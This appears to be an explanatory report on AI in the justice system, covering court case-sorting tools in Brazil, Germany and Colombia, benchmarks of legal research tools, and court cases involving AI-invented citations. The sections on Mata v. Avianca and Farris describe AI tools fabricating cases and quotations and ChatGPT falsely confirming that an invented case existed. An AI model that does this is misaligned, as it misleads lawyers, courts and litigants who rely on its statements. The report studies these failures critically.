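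Supporters credit VICTOR with saving considerable time and reducing the number of appeals, citing official caseload statistics. But it's impossible to separate the software's effect from that of other changes using those statistics. In October 2018, while the project was getting under way, the court reorganised its staff and gave the units that screen appeals a formal place in the president's office. The statistics also don't show how often VICTOR picks the right theme. A blind expert check of a random sample, as in document review, would measure this.

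In a master's dissertation on how the court has handled VICTOR's transparency and explainability, Coelho (2025) describes the system as already implemented. Transparency would help a litigant challenge a match, but a court can explain a match clearly and still have chosen the wrong theme.

### OLGA: stacks of diesel claims

Stuttgart is home to large carmakers, and car owners have filed so many lawsuits there over diesel emissions that the Higher Regional Court had nearly 15,000 appeals pending and four panels of judges handling only these cases. The law firms assemble their filings from standard blocks of text. Some filings run to more than 180 pages, and the few facts that matter appear in a different place each time.

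The court has used OLGA, developed with IBM, since November 2022. Spoenle, in *OLGA – der KI-Assistent für Dieselverfahren* (2024), and Metz (2024), in *KI-basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz*, describe how it works:

1. The software analyses the lower court's judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply. It extracts details that the judges have chosen, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the maker had to call the car in for repair.
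2. It uses these details to suggest a case group. The judges define the groups and can correct the suggestion.
3. Judges filter the list and work through similar cases as a stack. They can also schedule cases with the same lawyers for the same day.
4. If the judges intend to reject an appeal without a hearing, OLGA fills in their standard order with details such as the purchase price and mileage.

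Neither Spoenle, a judge at the court, nor Metz, who works for IBM, gives an error rate. Metz promises "massive" time savings but gives no figure. The state's justice ministry declared OLGA a success in November 2023, in a reply published in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2024). The ministry relied on the judges' impression that they found the disputed points much faster, and on their estimate that clearing the backlog without OLGA would take many years. It also quoted the judge responsible for the project, in words that appear in Spoenle's chapter. The judges know their own work and may well be right, but the ministry cited no measurements.

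A simple trial could have timed judges preparing similar files with and without OLGA. Comparing the number of cases closed before and after OLGA arrived would be less useful, because the panels stopped rejecting appeals without a hearing while they waited for higher courts to rule.

After Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2023, the Stuttgart judges had to decide which new facts OLGA should look for, such as a car's remaining value. If a court keeps its old case groups after the law changes, the standard order can be wrong even when every extracted detail is correct. Judges would have to redefine the groups.

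The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (2025) reports that the higher regional court in Karlsruhe was also using OLGA by April 2025. The ministry added that it was not pursuing systems that propose decisions. This is true of OLGA in that judges write the standard orders, but a group that OLGA suggests can point to a particular order.

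### PretorIA: labels for rights petitions

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect their fundamental rights by filing a petition called a *tutela*, and the judge must rule within ten days. Every ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court for possible review. The court received 620,242 of these files in 2019 and issued 404 judgments on tutelas, about one for every 1,500 files, though some judgments covered several cases. Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026) reports that the court receives about 5,000 files a day in 2026, up from 2,400 in 2019.

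Each month, two of the court's judges form a Selection Chamber. Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA y la automatización del procesamiento de causas de derechos humanos*, an independent study from the research centre Dejusticia, describe three ways for a case to reach it:

- Court staff or one of the two judges propose it. Law students on placement write most of the summaries that staff use for this.
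- A member of the public asks for it within a set period.
- After the chamber has turned a case down, another judge of the court or one of three public authorities, including the ombudsman, asks the chamber to think again. They have 15 days.

PretorIA supports the staff who propose cases. It labels lower-court rulings with categories that the court has defined, starting with cases about health care. When Saavedra and Upegui studied it, the software used rules written by people to look for certain words and sentence patterns, and did not learn from examples. Staff could see which categories it had found in a ruling, search by category or keyword, and view statistics. The software did not rank cases or suggest any for selection.

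PretorIA's developer, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, claimed on its website that the system had picked 32 priority cases out of 2,016 in under two minutes, work that would take a person 96 working days. Saavedra and Upegui traced the figures to an earlier trial of a different system, Prometea, which can also draft legal opinions for prosecutors in Buenos Aires. The figures would prove little even for Prometea, because they don't show whether those 32 cases were the most urgent or what the software missed.

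The court's team had labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand to check the software and planned to label new batches regularly. The study ends in December 2020, before the launch planned for 2021, so it has no accuracy rate and no measured time saving to support the claim that PretorIA would speed up selection.

### Whether sorting a case is deciding it

One argument for calling this work administrative is that PretorIA finds information already in the ruling, which a student would otherwise have to look for, and does not determine whether a hospital violated a patient's rights. Saavedra and Upegui add that nobody has a legal right to have the court review their case, and that the parties have already had access to two levels of court. They saw no tangible risk to people's rights from the system as designed.

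The Corte Constitucional (2024) held in ruling T-323, on the use of generative AI in tutela cases, that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however simple the case, but may help with administration and managing documents. The EU's AI Act also treats administrative support differently from help with judging.

The reply is that a petition the court never selects has in effect been decided, because the lower court's ruling stands and the petitioner cannot appeal against non-selection. The Constitutional Court has held that selection is a judicial act, never an administrative one. This did little for petitioners, since the court concluded that a request for review lacks the legal status of an ordinary petition to a public authority. But if selection is judicial when members of the public ask for an answer, the court cannot easily call it administrative when software does part of it.

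Litigants also have a stake in which cases the court selects. The court tightened its rules in 2015 after one of its judges was accused of taking bribes to influence that choice.

Whether PretorIA's labels affect the outcome depends on how staff use them. If a student reads every ruling and uses the labels only to find the relevant passage faster, they can correct a missing label. If staff search for a label and open only the results, nobody reads a ruling that should have the label but doesn't. That ruling is like a mammogram the software has scored as low risk, except that the petitioner has no equivalent of the patient's next screening.

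With so many cases, staff are under pressure to search rather than read them all. At the pace in the laboratory's advertisement, one person reads 21 rulings a day, so reading 5,000 a day would take nearly 240 people. If 50 of those 5,000 involved an urgent denial of treatment and the rules found 90% of them, a search would miss five a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Some of these would still reach the judges by another route.

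New kinds of cases are at a particular disadvantage because PretorIA can only apply categories that someone has already defined. Staff who relied on searches would tend to find more of the violations the court already knows about, even though one of the court's published reasons for selecting a case is that it raises a novel issue.

So the administrative view is right about the labelling, but the reply is right about any rule that leaves unlabelled cases unread. The court's judges should set such a rule openly, just as a screening programme has to choose a threshold, rather than let it develop from how busy staff use a search box.

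The argument that sorting is administrative is weaker for VICTOR and OLGA than for PretorIA, whose labels carry no legal answer. A theme that VICTOR identifies in Brazil may come with a binding ruling, and a group that OLGA identifies in Stuttgart may come with a standard order. Martins, Reis and Andrade examine VICTOR against the principle that judges cannot delegate judging. A judge who confirms a match still makes the decision, but approving many matches without reading them comes close to delegating it.

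### What a judge would need to see

A judge can catch a misread fact only by comparing it with the file. OLGA makes this easy by letting the judge click on an extracted detail to see the passage it came from. If the documents contain several or conflicting answers, OLGA shows them and leaves the choice to the judge. Spoenle writes that this happens in quite a few cases, which seems to conflict with his conclusion that handling mass claims manually is a thing of the past.

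It is harder to notice an argument that the software was never told to look for. Suppose 60 appeals concern the same engine, and one owner also argues that the dealer gave a written promise about emissions. Every detail OLGA extracted could be correct, and the case could meet all the criteria for its group, yet the standard order would not answer that argument. A judge who checked only the extracted details would miss it, and so would not have considered the owner's individual circumstances. Wolff, in the same volume as Spoenle, argues that hearing a party requires this as well as recording the information correctly.

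To notice the dealer's promise, the judge would need to see how this appeal differs from the other 59. The law firms reuse blocks of text, so software could hide the shared passages and highlight the rest. The state has already piloted a separate tool, DOCCO, that compares documents and marks the differences. For a Brazilian appeal, the judge would also need to see the other themes that fit most closely and the wording that distinguishes them.

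None of this reveals a case that the software put somewhere else, because a judge working through a stack can notice an appeal that doesn't belong there but not one that is missing. In Colombia, staff could sample the rulings that nobody had proposed, as lawyers sample unread documents. About 100,000 rulings arrive each month, at 5,000 a day. If one in a hundred of the unproposed rulings deserved the judges' attention, a sample of 500 would contain about five, enough to show that the search was missing a lot. Staff could then check which labels those rulings lacked.

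### What a litigant can do

The German litigant is in the best position to correct a mistake. Before a court rejects an appeal without a hearing, the Code of Civil Procedure requires it to tell the parties why and give the appellant time to respond. A car owner who reads that the court has identified the wrong engine can say so before the decision. This is a useful second check because the owner knows the car better than the judge or the software. It works only if the order states the facts it relies on and the lawyer, who may have hundreds of similar clients, reads it carefully.

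In Brazil, a party whose case is on hold because of a theme can ask the court to let the case proceed by showing that it raises a different question. The party has to find that difference, which is easier if the court discloses which theme it chose and why.

A Colombian petitioner can ask the Selection Chamber to consider the case, whatever labels PretorIA gave it. This protects people who know about the procedure and act in time. If the chamber turns the case down, the petitioner must hope that one of the judges or authorities with the power to insist on its selection does so within 15 days. The law does not require the chamber to explain why it passed over a case, and its deliberations are confidential, so a petitioner would be unlikely to find out that a missing label was the reason.

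The court told Saavedra and Upegui that it would publish PretorIA's source code. Researchers could then run the rules on past rulings to look for kinds of cases that the labels miss, which no single petitioner could do.

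## Legal research tools: faster work and unreliable citations

A judge in Stuttgart can click on a fact that OLGA extracted and see the passage it came from. A lawyer who asks an AI tool a question of law can usually click through to a case too, but may have to read much of it to check whether it supports the answer.

Most American lawyers look up the law in one of two subscription databases, LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. In late 2023, both companies added RAG tools that take a question in ordinary English and return a few paragraphs with linked citations, but an answer can be wrong even when the case it cites is real.

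### Where an answer goes wrong

In *Arturo D.*, California's courts allowed police to search a car for identification without a warrant when the driver couldn't produce a licence. A later judgment, *People v. Lopez*, overturned that rule. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, gave the old rule as current law and cited *Lopez* in support. Their other examples show how each step of RAG can produce similar errors.

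The search may return a passage that sounds similar but concerns a different legal issue. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The search can also fail when the question doesn't name the legal issue. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guidance written by the company's own lawyers, returned material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The relevant sources were about negligence, which the question didn't mention.

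A passage on the right issue may still not apply, because the law differs between states and changes over time. *Lopez* is hard for a search engine to handle because a court that overturns a rule usually has to describe it first, and a passage describing the old rule would match the lawyer's question very well. In another answer, Lexis+ AI used a case about tax court deadlines for a question about bankruptcy deadlines.

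The model then has to identify what the court decided. A judgment also sets out each side's arguments and the lower court's reasoning, which the judges may reject. Only the *holding*, the court's ruling on the point in dispute, can bind later courts. Westlaw's tool, AI-Assisted Research, wrote that a court had recognised players' rights to content they made in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described an announcement by the game's owner. The tool also stated the opposite of the US Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*.

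A real citation can make a false statement look checked. For the "equity clean-up" doctrine, Lexis+ AI cited a case that discussed only a different doctrine, "clean hands". Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case and gave no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. If so, this safeguard left the statements most likely to be wrong without citations.

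The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, though not which passages the model received. From this they worked out the likely causes of each tool's errors, some of which had more than one:

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
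| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

A better LLM should reduce the errors in the bottom row, which were the main problem for Westlaw's tool. It would help Lexis+ AI less, because a model can't use a case the search didn't find.

### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to the tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones they knew would fail, and they graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as incomplete if it didn't address the question or gave no citations for its main points. They called an answer a *hallucination* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim.

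Many people use "hallucination" only for fabricated output, such as an invented case. The researchers also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the case cited for it is about something else.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions and accurate ones to only 19%.

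A lawyer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, so the error rate among complete answers is more worrying. It was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw's tool. Length may explain part of the difference, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. A longer answer has more statements that could be false and takes longer to check.

Before the tests, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article by a practising lawyer. Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had shown a lower rate, but LLRX quotes a legal technology blog that says the companies have not published their data. LexisNexis said it had promised only hallucination-free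 linked citations, not perfect answers. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case.

A stronger objection is that the questions were hard. About a third depended on differences between courts or on changes in the law, and 22 contained a false premise, such as the idea that a pedestrian can be guilty of stealing sunlight from solar panels. The researchers accept that their percentages don't estimate how often the tools failed in ordinary use. They were testing whether RAG had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed, and it clearly had not.

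These figures are out of date because LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. The newer products have not ended the problem. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court found false quotations in briefs prepared with CoCounsel.

### Newer tests, and the vendors missing from them

The main comparison of 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, leaves out both companies. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. Three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered the questions in July 2025. So did lawyers from an American firm, who could use any resource except generative AI. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and the lawyers scored 71%. The legal tools scored higher than ChatGPT for citing good sources, 76% to 70%.

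Graders gave each answer up to three points. An answer that reached the right conclusion despite a minor misreading of the law still earned two, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were right. Magesh and colleagues would have counted an answer with such a misreading as a hallucination, so the 80% can't be compared with Lexis+ AI's 65%.

The grading also favoured long answers. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% with a short answer that left out the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. They recognised that a California question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" was about securities and got full marks, while some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question. The questions also specified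 which law to search, which removed one possible source of search errors.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the benchmark, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, which Vals AI allows any vendor to do. vLex said the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. If vendors tend to withdraw when they expect a poor score, the published results will make legal AI look better than it is. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. CoCounsel took part in Vals AI's earlier report on other legal tasks, *Vals Legal AI Report*, but Lexis+ AI withdrew from it.

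Researchers at Stanford tested products from both of the big companies themselves. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, studied tools that survey a legal question across all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, such as whether a state helps unemployed people start businesses. They compared the answers with tables that government attorneys spend more than six months compiling:

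| | Correct answers | Share of the laws in the tables that it found | Share of its "yes" answers that matched the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. When asked which states can deduct overpaid food aid from unemployment benefits, it sometimes cited laws about deducting child support. A lawyer can catch this error by reading the cited statute. Lexis+ AI mostly made the opposite error, missing laws that existed, which is harder to catch because there is no citation to check.

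Both scores are probably somewhat too low, because the government's tables were incomplete. Afane and colleagues discovered this while checking STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. STARA appeared to have found 181 laws that did not exist, but 135 were real laws that the attorneys had missed. Correcting for this raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not have the resources to fully correct the commercial tools' scores, so comparing the 92% with the 58% and 64% would be unfair. On three questions they checked, only 5 of Westlaw's 47 apparent false positives turned out to be right. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation.

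Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the user asked about. In a small test, asking about three states at a time instead of all 50 changed 12 of 24 answers and raised accuracy from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who needs only a few states may get more accurate answers by selecting just those.

Even a system that is rarely wrong about any single point can often produce a flawed answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best of them, which used the LLM GPT-5, only 1.5% of the claims about data protection were unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 claims each. If each claim has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an answer contains at least one is

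1 − 0.985^18 ≈ 24%.

The researchers found that 20% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference answer didn't support. Some of these claims may have been true. The worst system made an unsupported claim in nearly half of its answers.

The search method also affects the quality of answers, but the same change can help one model and hurt another. When Das and colleagues replaced a keyword search with one based on meaning, the share of flawed answers on data protection rose from 20% to 36% with GPT-5 but fell from 31% to 20% with GPT-4. A firm can't assume that a component that improved one product will improve another.

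Practising lawyers see similar errors. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. The lawyer gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The AI might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but the case does not contain what the AI reported.

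### Two trials with law students

These tests measure the tools alone. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of people using AI for legal analysis. The law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

A second trial tested newer tools. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI was vLex's RAG tool. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The trial had 137 students, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* by Clio, which now owns Vincent AI.

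Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The gains were especially large for complex work such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. With no change in quality, gains of this size would mean finishing the work in 43% to 67% of the usual time. Quality also improved, so part of the gain was probably better work, and the students probably saved less time than this.

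The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview led to some hallucinations in the students' work, while students with Vincent AI had about as many as students with no AI. vLex said in a press release, *Ready for Primetime* (2025), that Vincent AI's users had fewer than the unaided students, but the published paper says only that the tool did not increase hallucinations. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the trial.

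This result is encouraging for RAG, but the trial compared one RAG product with one reasoning model, and the two differed in other ways too. It also isn't clear whether Vincent AI made few mistakes or the students caught them. A firm would want to know which, because a busy associate might check less carefully than a student in an experiment.

In April 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland and Erbsen, published a trial of whether using AI early in a task weakens a lawyer's own reasoning later. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how about 100 upper-level students worked through three stages:

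1. They summarised and combined a set of legal sources, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner.
2. They applied the law to a client's problem, all without AI. Those who had used it in the first stage still did better.
3. They all used AI to revise their memos. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse.

The second result should reassure anyone who fears that AI stops people from thinking. Bednar and colleagues suggest that the first group began the analysis with a better understanding of the sources. But the trial covered only one sequence of tasks, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study looked for a loss of skill after months of regular AI use. A student might understand one set of cases better with AI's help and still become a weaker researcher after relying on it for two years.

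Chance could partly explain the third result. Grades depend partly on luck, so the highest-scoring drafts will tend to score lower the second time and the lowest-scoring ones higher, whatever happens in between. Everyone revised with AI, so the trial had no unaided group for measuring the size of this effect. AI could still plausibly harm good drafts, because a strong memo has more good points to lose and a student may accept a smoother sentence without noticing that it has dropped a qualification.

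Neither trial tested practising lawyers. An experienced lawyer would probably gain less than a student from an AI summary of a familiar area of law, and would be quicker to notice a misstated holding. These differences may be smaller in an unfamiliar area. Students also have no client and no duty to a court, so they may spend less time checking than a lawyer would have to.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

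The lawyers in the Vals AI study took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes. Suppose a tool takes one minute and cites six cases. If the lawyer needs two minutes to check each case, the job takes 13 minutes, which saves about 10 minutes. If each check takes four minutes, the job takes 25 minutes, slightly longer than doing the research by hand. The time saved therefore depends on how many cases the tool cites and how quickly the lawyer can check each one.

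Confirming that a case exists takes seconds in a good database, so most of the checking time is spent reading it. According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), even reading the case isn't always enough, because it must also fit the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings.

How many of these checks are worth doing depends on what the answer is for. A lawyer exploring an unfamiliar subject can follow a wrong lead for a few minutes and lose little. Magesh and colleagues recommend using the tools as the first step of research rather than as the final authority. A lawyer has to do all of these checks before citing a case in a brief. One who skips some of them because a link leads to a real case risks the mistake that some doctors made with CORA's citations.

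General chatbots may be making legal research harder. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or had a different name from the one cited. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate.

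Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations in other documents, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Lesser-known cases may support a better argument, but a lawyer is less likely to recognise them and may struggle to find them in a free database.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case summaries written by LLMs, and gave AI systems tools to search for the cases:

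| Checker | Errors found | Share of its warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

Most of the checkers were good at spotting cases that did not exist. GPT-5 also found 83% of the passages that misstated what a case had decided, so a lawyer who relied on it would miss about one in six of these errors. It found only 53% of the wrong page references. More than half of its warnings were false alarms, each of which someone has to look into. These checkers could save time as a first pass, but a lawyer would still need to read the cases they cleared.

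Human researchers also make mistakes. The government attorneys in the Stanford study overlooked at least 135 state laws, and Liu and colleagues' checker found more than ten citation mistakes in briefs written before LLMs were in use. A lawyer with enough time might do best to research the question separately and then compare the result with the AI's. This would save no time, but it would catch omissions by both the lawyer and the AI.

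When lawyers skip the checks, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do them. People who represent themselves often can't do them properly, because they don't have Westlaw or LexisNexis, where a single search can cost up to $100. Free American databases leave out some judgments and often lack the official page numbers. These gaps affect AI checkers too. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations that were missing from the free database it used, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers all of the country's courts, and a Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search" there.

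## Invented cases and false quotations in court filings

Lawyers and people representing themselves keep citing cases that don't exist, even though checking that a case exists takes seconds. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who maintains a public database of these incidents, had found 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

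### How a language model invents a case

An LLM writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. American case citations are easy to predict because they all follow the same pattern: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page number, and then the court and year. A model learns this pattern far better than it learns most individual cases. Many documents cite *Brown v. Board of Education* with the same numbers, so the most likely continuation is also correct. For an obscure case, or a point of law that no court has accepted, the model can still complete the pattern with names and numbers that suit the subject. Unless the developer has connected it to a search tool, the model cannot check whether the case exists.

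The best-known examples come from a 2023 case in which lawyers gave a New York court several opinions written by ChatGPT. One of these opinions cited further cases, which Judge P. Kevin Castel compared with the real law reports in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two of them look like half-remembered versions of real citations:

| Citation in ChatGPT's opinion | Real case with the same name |
|---|---|
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | 516 U.S. 217 (1996) |
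| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | 330 F.3d 111 (2d Cir. 2003) |

Both citations have the correct case name and volume number, but everything after that is wrong. Neither real case discussed the bankruptcy question that ChatGPT cited it for.

The wording of the request also matters. When the lawyer first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy extends the deadline for suing the airline, it cited no cases. It invented cases after he asked it to "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases". Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes an earlier ruling that AI is more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones fit the request. A lawyer with a weak argument is therefore most at risk, and has the most reason to welcome what the model produces. OpenAI's further explanation is that training and testing reward a guess more than an answer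 of "I don't know".

Asking the same model to confirm the case repeats the process that invented it. The model has no source to consult, so it writes a likely answer, and in a conversation that has treated the case as real from the start, that answer is yes. The model still has the same gaps in its knowledge, so the check misses nearly all of the original errors. A chatbot that searches a case database before replying can do better, but then the evidence is the search result, which the lawyer can look at directly.

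### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. His firm mostly worked in state courts, and its research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

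Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so a colleague of more than 25 years, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had checked the style and grammar but had not opened any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it to Schwartz, who read it but withdrew nothing. At some point Schwartz looked for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the invented cases, and could not find it. He later testified that he "just never thought it could be made up" and that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access.

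Castel searched for the cases too, and in April he ordered the lawyers to produce copies. On 25 April, they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Another invented opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT about the cases it had given him. Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* lists his questions, which included whether *Varghese* was real and what the source was. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May, Schwartz said he had relied on this assurance. In June, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel took the change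 of story as evidence of bad faith.

On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

Schwartz ran the right check and got the right result, but he trusted ChatGPT more than the database. This is an extreme form of automation bias, because he had seen evidence that the tool was wrong. LoDuca, the second reader, could not correct him because he had checked only the prose.

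Castel attached the text of the invented *Varghese* case to his order as a warning, and both Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded it into their databases with working links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both services replaced the text with an image within days. The lawyers' defence counsel also filed a brief that listed three of the invented cases as authorities, but soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

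### *United States v. Farris*

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit case, involved Westlaw's CoCounsel, a specialist legal product. John Farris had pleaded guilty, and the trial court increased his offence level under the federal sentencing guidelines for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe then spent six hours working on the draft. He used the same process for the reply brief.

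The appeals judges became suspicious because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found these errors:

| What the brief told the court | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The guidelines' commentary says that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | The quotation is not there |
| *United States v. Washington* reversed an increase on similar facts, with a quotation | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is not there |
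| *United States v. Anthony* rejected an increase because nothing showed that the defendant directed anyone, with a quotation | The court ruled on a narrow counting question, the defendant had admitted directing others, and the quotation is not there |

The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so Howe had not attached a real quotation to the wrong case. Every error favoured Farris, as ChatGPT's invented cases had all supported Mata.

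Howe had six hours, which was more than enough time to read both judgments. He said he had used the time to add to the draft, and admitted that he had not properly checked what CoCounsel wrote. A lawyer can spend hours improving a brief's argument and wording without opening a source, and may see no reason to check a false quotation if it is written in a judge's style. The doctors who edited AI discharge papers had a similar problem with wrongly expanded abbreviations.

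Howe admitted the errors when the court asked, and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges credited his candour but removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent their opinion to the officials responsible for lawyer discipline. They said citing real cases did not excuse him. Farris needed a new lawyer and new briefs, which delayed his appeal.

### Which check catches which error

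The errors in these cases, and in the AI research tools discussed earlier, fall into four types:

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | *Varghese* | Looking up the citation and comparing the name |
| False quotation | The words attributed to *Washington* | Searching the judgment for the words |
| Misstated holding | The claim that *Washington* reversed an increase | Reading the judgment |
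| Outdated law | The overturned California rule on car searches | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case, and then reading the later case |

Software that checks citations must compare case names because an invented citation can point to a real page. The citation for the invented case *Varghese* leads to a page in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, so software that confirmed only that the page existed would have accepted it. UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same citation.

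Searching an opinion for a quotation takes little longer than looking up the case. Lawyers often shorten quotations or change a word in brackets, so searching for a distinctive phrase works better than searching for the whole sentence. But finding the words does not prove that the court endorsed them, since the judge may have been describing an argument before rejecting it.

Catching a misstated holding requires reading the case closely. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, and that someone skimming the case may also miss the error because it concerns a related area of law.

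Elrod writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), an opinion of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that real cases with false contents are now a common form of the problem. The judges listed 16 false quotations and five other misstatements in one reply brief. *Fletcher* and *Farris* together list 26 errors. Checking that each cited case existed would have caught none of them, because every case was real. Searching the cited documents for the quoted words would have caught the 19 false quotations. Finding six of the other seven errors required reading the cited case. Finding the last required reading the court file, because the brief falsely denied that the other side had served a motion.

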